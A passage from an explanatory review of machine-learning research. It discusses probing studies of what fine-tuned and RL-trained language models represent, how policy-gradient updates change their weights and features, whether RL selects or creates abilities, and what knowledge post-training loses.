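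To choose the next action, the model only needs to know that the next object is the letter and that the letter is within reach. To know the value of every action, it also needs the agent's position, what the agent is holding, what else is within reach and which containers the agent still has to visit. Neither the coat in Crate A nor the crown in Basket C has to move, so swapping them in both the current and target arrangements wouldn't change the value of any action. To predict the result of any possible series of moves, the model needs the location of every object. It doesn't need the names of the containers for any of these three purposes, because the agent simply moves left or right.

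Li and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They first gave each model the task with two worked examples in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 example solutions. The success rate rose from 3% to 88% for Llama 2 13B and from 2% to 92% for Mistral.

They trained probes on the activations at the last token before each action, which the model uses to predict that action. To compare facts that are easy to guess with facts that are hard to guess, they converted each probe's score $x$ into a recovery rate,

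$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\max(x - b,\, 0)}{1 - b} \times 100\%,$$

where $b$ is the score from guessing answers at random in proportion to how often they occur. If guessing scores 0.2 and the probe scores 0.6, the recovery rate is 50%. The table shows the results for Llama 2 13B.

| Fact | Coarsest abstraction that needs it | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | None | 21% | 18% |
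| Where each object is | Dynamics | 4% | 8% |
| Where each object should end up | Dynamics | 11% | 11% |
| What the agent should end up holding | Dynamics | 7% | 6% |
| What the agent is holding | Action values | 32% | 29% |
| Where the agent is | Action values | 17% | 98% |
| What is within reach | Action values | 44% | 91% |
| Which containers the agent still has to visit | Action values | 0% | 59% |
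| Next object to handle | Best action | 12% | 80% |
| Where to find that object | Best action | 18% | 92% |

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically raised scores for goal-related facts by about 40 to 70 points and changed those for object locations and container names by less than 5. The pattern was much the same in a second version of the task, where the agent moved food between rooms on a small grid.

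Some of the gains were inevitable, because a model that usually writes the correct action must represent the next object and where to find it by the time it writes. The agent's position and the rest of its route also became readable, which is more informative because the model could have chosen many of its actions without representing the whole route.

The recovery rate for one goal-related fact, what the agent was holding, didn't follow the pattern and stayed at about 30%. But the agent can only put down something it is holding, and 97% of the fine-tuned model's answers obeyed the rules, so the model probably used information about what was held from somewhere the probe didn't read.

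### Where the missing locations were

A probe for an object's location needs an input that identifies the object. In the main tests, the researchers used the embedding of the word for the object, a fixed list of numbers that the network starts from whenever the word appears. For the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, they then tried the network's activations where the text mentioned the object.

From the activations for the words naming the objects alone, probes recovered the objects' current locations at 96%, their target locations at 95% and the containers' names at 100%. Adding the activations from the point of decision lowered the figure for current locations slightly, to 93%, but raised the figure for what was within reach from 42% to 92%.

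The network therefore still held the locations, though not at the point where it chose an action. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, computes activations for every token in its input, and an operation called attention makes those activations available at every later step. The model can look up an object's location at the words for that object when it needs it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model combines the locations with the agent's position to work out what is within reach, and represents only the result when it chooses an action. So a low recovery rate in the table isn't evidence that fine-tuning erased anything.

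Some of the 96% score may come from objects that never moved, since most mentions of an object come before the agent has moved anything, and a language model's activations at a word can't depend on later text. The experiment also tests facts the model had just read in its prompt, while the claim about pretraining concerns facts stored in the weights. A model could ignore the coat in its prompt while moving the beer and still have everything it learned about chemistry in pretraining.

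The facts that probes could read from the model when it had to make a decision depended on its task. In the original task, the objects' colours were irrelevant. The researchers made another version in which the agent had to paint some objects, and fine-tuned a second copy of Llama 2 13B on it. They then tested whether probes could detect that an object within reach was not a given colour, which matters when deciding whether to paint it. The recovery rate was 0% for the copy trained on the original task and 38% for the copy that had to paint. The objects' actual colours remained almost unreadable in both, at 0% and 2%. The second copy therefore represented roughly the part of the colour information that its task required.

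More capable models showed a similar pattern without fine-tuning on the task. With two worked examples in its prompt, Phi-3 17B succeeded 19% of the time. Probes recovered the agent's position at 76% and where to find the next object at 60%, but the locations of all the objects at only 8%. For the much smaller Pythia 70M, the probe figures were 4%, 15% and 6%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to better pretraining. But the Phi-3 models they used had been instruction-tuned and Pythia had not, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and size.

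Phi-3 17B also represented the containers' names, which the task didn't require. Probes recovered them at 40%, compared with 18% for Pythia. After fine-tuning on the task, Phi-3's figure fell to 23%, the study's clearest case of task training removing an irrelevant fact from the point of decision.

All the fine-tuning in this study was supervised, so the results aren't evidence about what reinforcement learning does. They are closer to the taxi-route result, where every training example served the same purpose.

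### Why Othello can't separate the explanations

Probes can recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations. Many researchers took this as evidence that the network had learned a general model of the game, but Li, Cao and Cheung point out that a network that represented only what it needed to predict legal moves would look much the same. Most of the board can be worked out from a list of all the legal moves, so the board is almost the same as the coarsest abstraction that the task allows. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because every model learned the same game.

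The overlap isn't complete, though, because two different boards can allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to confuse such boards. They found the same tendency in a much simpler world, a line of up to five positions on which an agent can step left, step right or stay still. All the positions between the two ends allow the same three moves, and the models were more likely to confuse these positions with each other than with the ends. These results favour the coarser abstraction.

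It is useful for an Othello model to track discs that don't affect the current legal moves, because they may affect which moves are legal ten turns later. But a transformer has access to every earlier move at each turn, so it could work out a disc's colour when it starts to matter.

The Rubik's Cube is a better test because an ordinary cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements but only 18 possible moves, so the best move reveals almost nothing about the colours. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained only on the best moves learned to solve cubes while relying less on a readable representation of the colours than models that had also learned to predict them. Probes read the colours less accurately in the models trained only on moves, and editing the represented colours was less likely to steer the next move.

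### Whether aimless practice helps

Models trained on efficient solutions may represent only what those solutions require, so Li and colleagues tested whether models learn more about the world from less efficient ones. They added random legal moves to the solutions and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the result. Average recovery fell from 88% to 72% for the facts needed to find the best action, and from 73% to 63% for those needed for action values. Recovery of the facts needed to preserve the dynamics didn't improve, going from 31% to 27%.

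A June 2026 study seems to conflict with this. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on two planning problems, stacking blocks and delivering packages by plane. They used three kinds of training plan, in equal numbers: optimal plans from a standard planning program, random walks of two to five valid actions with the end state taken as the goal, and random walks that never returned to an earlier state.

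Almost all the resulting models solved new problems of a size seen in training at least 97% of the time. The researchers then stopped each model partway through a plan and checked whether it gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. They also tested the models on problems with more blocks than any in training.

| Training plans | Valid actions ranked first: blocks | Valid actions ranked first: packages | Goals reached with 6 blocks | Fully valid plans with 6 blocks |
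|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% | 72% |
| Random walks without repeats | 36% | 33% | 53% | 53% |
| Optimal | 9% | 4% | 59% | 64% |

By the ranking test, models trained on random walks recovered the world's rules much better than models trained on optimal plans. But a model trained on optimal plans learns to give valid but pointless actions a negligible probability, because they never appear in its training data. Using probes, Emami and colleagues could distinguish valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in every model, whatever plans it was trained on. The probes still worked well with 6 to 10 blocks. The choice of training plans greatly changed the probabilities the models gave to actions, but had little effect on how accurately validity could be probed.

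The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, training on aimless examples did little to improve what probes could read from the models' activations. When the planning models were trained on random walks, probes of their activations at the point of action could easily detect whether the robot arm was empty but had trouble detecting which block was on top of which. Similarly, the container models' activations didn't reveal where each object was.

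Models trained on random walks also failed on larger problems. With six blocks, they usually wrote valid plans but never reached the goal. Preventing repeats in the walks raised the success rate to 53%, about the same as for models trained on optimal plans, whose success rate varied widely between training runs. Broad coverage of possible states seems to matter more than randomness, which may help explain why random walks did so well in the Manhattan experiment.

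### Agents trained on rewards

Early evidence about reward-trained agents came from Atari games. In a short appendix, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) reported that probes did poorly at reading the state of the game from agents trained with RL, and called the result preliminary. Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) studied networks trained to simulate two of these games, Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the positions of objects and the score, and editing those representations changed the networks' predictions in related ways. This contrast is consistent with prediction preserving more than reward does, but it is only suggestive because the networks differed in many other ways.

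A network trained on prediction can also lose information that a task needs. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) trained networks in small worlds with a feature that mattered for choosing actions but that the actions couldn't affect. With several prediction losses that used no reward, probes identified the feature only 51–52% of the time in one of these worlds, where guessing would give 50%. A network retained the feature when its loss included the reward or when it had to reconstruct its input. The losses that failed train a network to predict its own summary of what comes next, and that summary can omit a feature. Next-token prediction is more like reconstruction in this respect, because it scores the model on the actual text.

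In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) asked whether reward alone teaches an agent the facts its task requires. The agents were very small networks, trained from scratch, that had to steer hidden machines whose state changed with every symbol. The agent chose about half the symbols, and the rest were random. In one task, it earned a reward if the final number of 1s was even, so it had to track whether the count so far was odd or even.

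Allchin trained agents on 153 new machines with three to seven states each. On 106 of them, probes recovered less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. The agents usually earned poor rewards on those machines too, reaching 85% of the best possible result on only two. Probe recovery fell below half on 86 of the 103 machines where no symbol ever brought two different states together, so that the agent could never safely forget the past, compared with 20 of the other 50. On one task, the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible result even though the state was easy to read.

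The agents therefore rarely earned high reward without a readable state, at least when the task depended on that state. These agents had not been pretrained. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5 language models, the state was partly readable before RL at the sequence lengths the models could learn, and it remained so during RL.

The most direct evidence about language models comes from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), which used RL to train three small instruction-tuned models to play tic-tac-toe. The trained models chose the best move between 27% and 76% of the time, depending on the model and the setting. Without RL, the models chose it at most 8% of the time with the same answer format.

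In the best model, probes identified whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal, with perfect scores both before and after RL. They were less accurate at recognising strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, scoring about 0.86 both times (guessing scores 0.5). In the middle layers, RL made the stage of the game much more prominent and the player to move much less prominent, but it didn't change how well the probes could read either.

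Nagar and Tan also copied activations from one position into the model while it was processing another. When they copied activations in a late layer, the model chose the move that suited the copied position in 66 of 100 pairs. Copying from the middle layers had no effect on its choice, so the prominent features there weren't directly determining the move. The model could also represent a fact without acting on it. When the researchers gave it impossible positions, the probes identified every one, but the model kept playing as usual.

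This is some evidence that RL can greatly improve a skill without removing readable information. But the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they couldn't detect any information the model lost while working towards a move. Tic-tac-toe also has very little irrelevant detail to lose, since any of the nine squares may affect the best move. The container task would be a harder test for RL, because a model can succeed at it while ignoring most of what the prompt describes.

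## What reinforcement learning changes inside the network

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so what the model already tends to write limits what it can learn from rewards. The same weights produce all of its answers, so rewarding answers on one subject can also change what it writes about another. Both effects follow from how a single update is calculated.

### One policy-gradient update

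Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model writes eight answers, two of which reach the correct product, 408. A program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe how this works in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for training reasoning models. Each answer gets an advantage,

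$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The weights $\theta$ then change by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

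The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The update moves the weights in that direction if the answer's advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so if a correct answer begins with a pointless sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely too.

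If all eight answers are wrong, they all equal the average and the update is zero. A good answer that the model didn't happen to write gets no push either. To see why, imagine a simpler model with a separate adjustable score $s_y$ for every possible answer, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{s_y}$. The update would change the score of answer $z$ by

$$\Delta s_z = \frac{\eta}{8}\Big[\sum_{i:\,y_i = z} A_i \;-\; p(z)\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\Big].$$

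The eight advantages add up to zero, so the second sum is zero. If the model never wrote $z$, the first sum has no terms. The score of $z$ therefore does not change, and its probability changes only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

In the experiment by Clay and colleagues, RL taught a film quotation to one model that initially wrote it about 3.5% of the time, but not to another that initially wrote it about 0.5% of the time. At those rates, the quotation appears in about a quarter of groups of eight answers from the first model and only about 4% of groups from the second. A third model, with 8 billion parameters, never wrote the quotation in 10,000 samples, either before or after RL. But when supervised fine-tuning first raised the probability to 43%, RL then raised it to 100%.

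A real language model has no separate score for each answer. To a good approximation, the update changes the probability of some other answer $z$ to some other prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta \ln p_\theta(z \mid x') \approx \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(z \mid x').$$

This is positive if the change in the weights also favours $z$, negative if it works against $z$, and zero only if the two are unrelated. Practice at 17 × 24 could improve the model's answer to 170 × 24, and it could also make the model slightly worse at naming the capital of Mongolia. Nothing in the reward would detect the second effect. A KL penalty wouldn't detect it directly either, because developers compute the penalty on the training prompts, and some now leave it out altogether. (*What knowledge post-training loses and what can be recovered* covers KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting.)

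Clay and colleagues measured this kind of spillover by training a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model with random rewards. With only 100 mathematics prompts, its score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. Its score on MMLU, most of which has little to do with mathematics, fell from about 65% to 62%, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from about 79% to 77%. With 10,000 prompts of many kinds, its scores on arithmetic, academic subjects and following instructions all collapsed. Random rewards are an extreme case, but these results suggest that training mostly harms performance on the subjects in the prompts and harms performance on other subjects a little.

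### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared ten open models before and after training with seven algorithms. It counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning changed 4–32% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94%.

The changes reached nearly every layer. When the researchers repeated the training on only the weights that had changed and froze the rest, they got an almost identical model, which did at least as well on tests. Several of the seven algorithms learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers instead of fresh samples, and they changed few weights too. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also changed few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from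 text it was already likely to write.

Rounding accounts for part of the effect. These models usually run with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For example, a weight of 0.0256 has to move by about 0.0001 before its rounded value changes. At a typical RL learning rate, one update moves it by roughly 0.000003, so this takes more than 30 updates in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of each weight, in which the small steps can add up. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

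The count for a whole training run also depends on the definition of "unchanged". A weight that moves from 0.0005 to 0.000508 has changed by 1.6%, enough to alter its rounded value, but a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 counts it as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a relative tolerance that detects any change in the rounded value, and found that RL had changed 46% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed tolerance and found 23% for the same model.

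In the models that Zhu and colleagues studied, RL changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, compared with 81–99% for supervised fine-tuning. The two highest RL figures came from a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights began to change. RL alters a model less than supervised fine-tuning, but the often-quoted figure of 5% depends partly on the number format, the learning rate and the length of training.

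### Where the changes go

Where the changes fall may matter more than how many there are. A weight matrix $W$ is a sum of simple patterns,

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots,$$

in order of strength. Each pattern responds to one direction $v_i$ in the matrix's input and adds to one direction $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest patterns are the matrix's principal directions, and they have the most influence on its output.

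Zhu and colleagues found that RL hardly altered these directions or their strengths, while supervised fine-tuning rotated the directions substantially. They also identified the individual weights that contribute most to the principal directions. RL changed fewer of those weights than expected by chance, and more of the very small weights. Rounding is again part of the reason, because a small weight needs only a small change to alter its rounded value.

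The pretrained network itself influences which weights RL changes, so rounding can't explain the whole pattern. RL tended to change the same weights in five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. The researchers also rearranged two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model in ways designed to leave its output the same. In those layers, RL's changes overlapped with its changes in the original model no more than expected by chance. In another test, training only the non-principal and very small weights, about 70% of the total, worked nearly as well as training all of them. Training only the principal weights gave the worst results.

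In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) split the change in each matrix into patterns in the same way. They kept only the strongest pattern, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model had about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy. That figure overstates the pattern's contribution, because the original model already had some of that accuracy. Still, a single pattern wasn't enough to reproduce the effects of supervised fine-tuning or of training on another model's answers, both of which made changes 10 to 100 times larger.

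Mukherjee and colleagues had found that RL's changes to each matrix involved almost as many independent patterns as the matrix allows. Both findings can be true if most of those patterns have little effect on scores on reasoning tests. The patterns might still affect something neither study tried to measure, such as recall of a rarely used fact.

### Small changes that interfere with each other

If RL made a few self-contained additions to a network, developers should be able to train two copies separately and add both sets of changes to the original. Wu and colleagues tried this with models trained on mathematics. The table shows the results of simple averaging for two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all descended from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

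| | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| Two RL models, average score | 89.1% | 76.3% |
| The two RL models merged | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| Two SFT models, average score | 86.5% | 58.5% |
| The two SFT models merged | 94.2% | 71.9% |

The merged RL model did worse than the original model on both tests, so combining two sets of useful changes damaged abilities the original already had. On MATH, the merged SFT model only recovered the original's accuracy after one of its parents had fallen to 46%, but on GSM8K it beat both parents. Smaller SFT models lost accuracy on MATH when merged, so the contrast with RL doesn't always hold.

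In nearly every layer, the changes from the two RL runs pointed in almost unrelated directions. This fits the finding that different runs tend to change the same weights, since they can change them by different amounts or in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run finds its own fragile shortcut to better reasoning. Their merging method, which settles conflicts in favour of the more sensitive model, removed much of the damage but usually not all of it. The K2 Team also merged its RL experts by combining their weights, so merging can evidently produce a usable model.

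The merging results suggest that the amount of change in the weights is not a reliable measure of how much knowledge was lost or preserved. RL can barely change the principal directions and still leave a network in a state where a small further change does a lot of harm.

### Tracking features through training

Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after RL. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into features, each a fixed direction that tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a unit of measurement or the end of a paragraph. Autoencoders trained separately on two versions of a model produce different lists of features, with no reliable way to match them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training one autoencoder on activations from every stage of RL, then freezing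 it so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had some post-training. They trained it with GRPO on mathematics for 600 steps and compared 13 versions. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 in an early layer and 0.060 in layer 27, the last one they examined. Only about ten of the 12,288 features in that layer changed substantially, but smaller shifts added up. The overlap between the sets of features active before and after training fell to 72%.

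The features that RL amplified responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. The features it suppressed responded to the people, objects and units in a problem, and to connecting phrases. A lower average activation doesn't mean that the model lost the information. Similarly, in the container task, facts missing at the point of decision were still available elsewhere in the network.

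To test whether the amplified features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the pre-RL model's activations, a technique called steering. They scored answers with the reward, which required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags, and with a more lenient score that accepted a correct answer in any format.

| | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
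|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering matched RL on all three measures, within the margin of error. RL more than tripled the strict score, but most of the improvement was in presentation rather than mathematical ability. In one example, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 both before and after RL, and the only important difference was that the trained version put the 7 in the wrapper.

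Longer training had a larger effect. When the researchers continued for another 2,000 steps without letting the learning rate decay, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Steering also reproduced only part of RL's effect. A small set of features seemed to support arithmetic, because removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2% while barely affecting MMLU. Adding those features to the untrained model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from RL in that test. The features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the untrained model.

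In another test, Du and colleagues took a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found 29 GSM8K problems that it failed before RL when it always chose the most likely token, but solved after RL. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model without RL. It solved all 29 problems at least once, and on average 23.5% of its answers were correct.

Worked examples in the prompt improved one model's accuracy almost as much as RL did on GSM8K, but much less on harder problems. On GSM8K, examples raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8% without RL, while RL without examples raised it to 76.0%. On the harder problems, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

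These results come mostly from models with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained briefly and only on mathematics. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters amplified similar formatting features, but the tests of cause and effect were inconclusive. The autoencoder also did not account for about half of the variation in the activations. A change in the model's knowledge of geography could have been in the unexplained half, or gone unnoticed because the researchers fed the model mathematics.

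### Whether RL selects abilities or creates them

Many researchers have interpreted results like the 29 problems as evidence that RL selects among abilities a base model already has. Yue and colleagues (2025) made the best-known argument for this view when they found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions if both get enough attempts at each problem. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They also tested a hybrid of the base and RL models, comparing the two models' most likely tokens at each step. If the tokens differed, the hybrid used the RL model's token. Otherwise, it sampled the next token from the base model as usual.

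| Problems solved within | Base model | RL model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 attempts | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 attempts | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 attempts | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the RL model, yet in the main experiment it recovered 90.5% of RL's improvement on a single attempt. The base model could evidently produce most of a solution if something else made a few choices for it.

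Those choices were hard to imitate. The RL model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. Forcing it to begin with "Alright, I" raised accuracy to only 11.6%, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Rules that inserted "Wait" at plausible points made the base model much worse. A method that favours answers to which the base model already gives high probability brought no gain on AIME, so RL had done more than make those answers more probable. When the hybrid solved problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

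The tie at 256 attempts is weaker evidence than it seems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. The base model's answers varied more than the RL model's, which gave it more chances to be right by luck. The hybrid's lead over the RL model also suggests that RL had taught useful choices while making the RL model's own answers too similar.

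Clay and colleagues found further support for selection. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already strong in mathematics, on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, and its test scores improved. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have strengthened something the model already tended to do.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RL can create abilities by improving the steps that make them up. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability

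$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024.$$

If RL raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the probability of getting all five right becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. The model now solves the problem about once in six attempts. Before, it almost never did, although it could already do every step some of the time.

To test this, Wang and colleagues invented notation for four algebraic systems, trained models with RL on single operations only, and tested them on problems requiring two to five operations in a row. The models solved problems they had previously failed, and their success rates correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some individual problems, because RL maximises the average reward and can weaken one skill while improving others.

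Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model never solves it in 128 attempts. A base model with a 0.0024 probability of success per attempt would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. But if the problem took 20 steps and the base model got each step right 30% of the time, it would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts. Raising the rate to 90% per step would make that about one in eight. Nobody could find the solution by sampling the base model, so for practical purposes RL would have created the ability.

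More informative rewards can also produce larger gains. Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised the success rate to 10%. When a second model gave credit for each of five intermediate results, the rate rose to 92%, and the trained model combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the one the researchers had supplied. The model could already solve the problem occasionally, and the researchers had to know the solution to design the reward, so the experiment shows how RL can build on partial success but not how it would discover something unknown.

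The chess study found both effects. RL mostly made success more reliable, but it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had rarely chosen. Du and colleagues cite other 2025 work in which prolonged RL extended what a model could solve. RL tends to look like selection when training is short and the problems are easy, and like creation when training is long and the problems have many steps. All the studies I have described as evidence for selection used small models, so we can infer little from them about the limits of RL at a leading developer.

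### What each answer means for other goals

If RL only selects among abilities the model already has, those abilities come from pretraining, as step 1 of the argument requires. A developer with a copy of the base model could select different abilities for a different goal. But with an all-or-nothing reward, this would still work better for familiar goals than for strange ones.

If RL creates abilities, next-token prediction didn't produce them, and they may be specific to the training task, because a reward gives a model practice only at what the task requires. But the experiment with invented algebra suggests that some of this practice transfers. The models used the single steps they had learned in longer problems for which they had never received a reward, and performing a step more reliably would help with any goal that depends on it.

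Goals that depend on steps other than the ones trained wouldn't benefit in the same way. Suppose a base model gets each step right 30% of the time in chemistry and contract law, and RL on chemistry problems raises only the chemistry steps to 70%. The model may know as much law as it did before, but it would be about 70 times as likely to solve a five-step problem in chemistry as one in law.

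## What knowledge post-training loses and what can be recovered

Suppose a base model correctly names Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia, but after post-training, a grading program marks its answer wrong. Training may have erased the fact from the weights. The model may still have the fact but no longer produce it in response to that question. Or it may have written "Ulaanbaatar" inside a line of Python code, which the program didn't check. The benchmark score falls by the same amount in each case, but only erasure makes the fact unavailable for every later goal.

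### How to tell erased knowledge from hidden knowledge

The three cases differ in what it takes to get the right answer back.

| What happened | What restores the right answer |
|---|---|
| The format spoiled the answer | A person reads it, or a more lenient program grades it |
| The model has the fact but didn't produce it | A different prompt, more attempts, a small edit to the weights, or brief training on other old facts |
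| Training erased the fact | Only teaching the fact again |

Recovering a fact shows that the model retained it only if the recovery method didn't supply it. If researchers briefly train a model on ten old facts and it then recalls hundreds of others, those others must have been in the weights all along. But if the training included the capital of Mongolia, a correct answer to that question isn't evidence that the model had retained it. Erasure is harder to establish than recovery, because a researcher who fails to elicit a fact with twenty prompts might have succeeded with another.

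Format can account for much of a change in score. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used RL to train three models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Answers the grading program couldn't read got the worst possible score, so a model's score was the share of readable answers multiplied by their average quality.

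Suppose training raises the readable share from 60% to 90% and the quality from 0.5 to 0.6, so the score, which is their product, rises from 0.30 to 0.54. If the format improves first, it adds $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. If the quality improves first, the format then adds $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. Zeng and colleagues average the two to get 0.165, or 69% of the 0.24 gain. By this method, format accounted for 62% of the improvement in GPT-OSS-20B, 55% in Llama 3.1 8B and 12% in Qwen3-8B. The same method would also divide a loss between format and quality.

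### Predicting text after preference training

Early evidence of a lasting loss came from tests of next-token prediction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned on human preferences. It measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the next-token loss, on web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and news articles. The tuned models predicted this text worse than the base models did. They also predicted instruction and chat datasets worse, although these are much closer to the conversations they were meant for.

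Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each collection of text. The tuned models still lagged behind, so a little more training wasn't enough to reverse the loss. The researchers conclude only that the ability isn't trivial to recover, and longer retraining might have closed the gap.

A model can become a worse predictor without losing any facts. Suppose writers begin a certain kind of sentence with "But" half the time and "However" the other half. A base model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats. If preference training teaches the model to write "However" 95% of the time, its average loss on the same text is

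$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.95 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.05 \approx 1.52.$$

Li and colleagues found narrowing of this kind. When the tuned models continued their own text, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. The researchers also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that, on average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs to make its own later text predictable to write a long, coherent answer, and that there may be a fundamental trade-off between acting well and predicting what everyone else would write.

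This kind of loss matters for step 4 because a base model serves many goals partly by continuing many kinds of document. A model narrowed to one way of writing may have as much knowledge of courts as before but be worse at predicting what a particular lawyer would say.

### Prediction and calibration in newer models

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also found that instruction tuning raised models' log loss on human text, and that it made the text they generated less varied. Both effects were stronger in larger models.

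Post-training can also damage calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration by the meaning of an answer, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same. They sampled many answers to each question and took the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated.

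Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to the pretraining loss. If a model is 70% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers. Pretraining should make this easy improvement if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It often can't when it still has to reason through the problem, which would explain why calibration fails with step-by-step reasoning.

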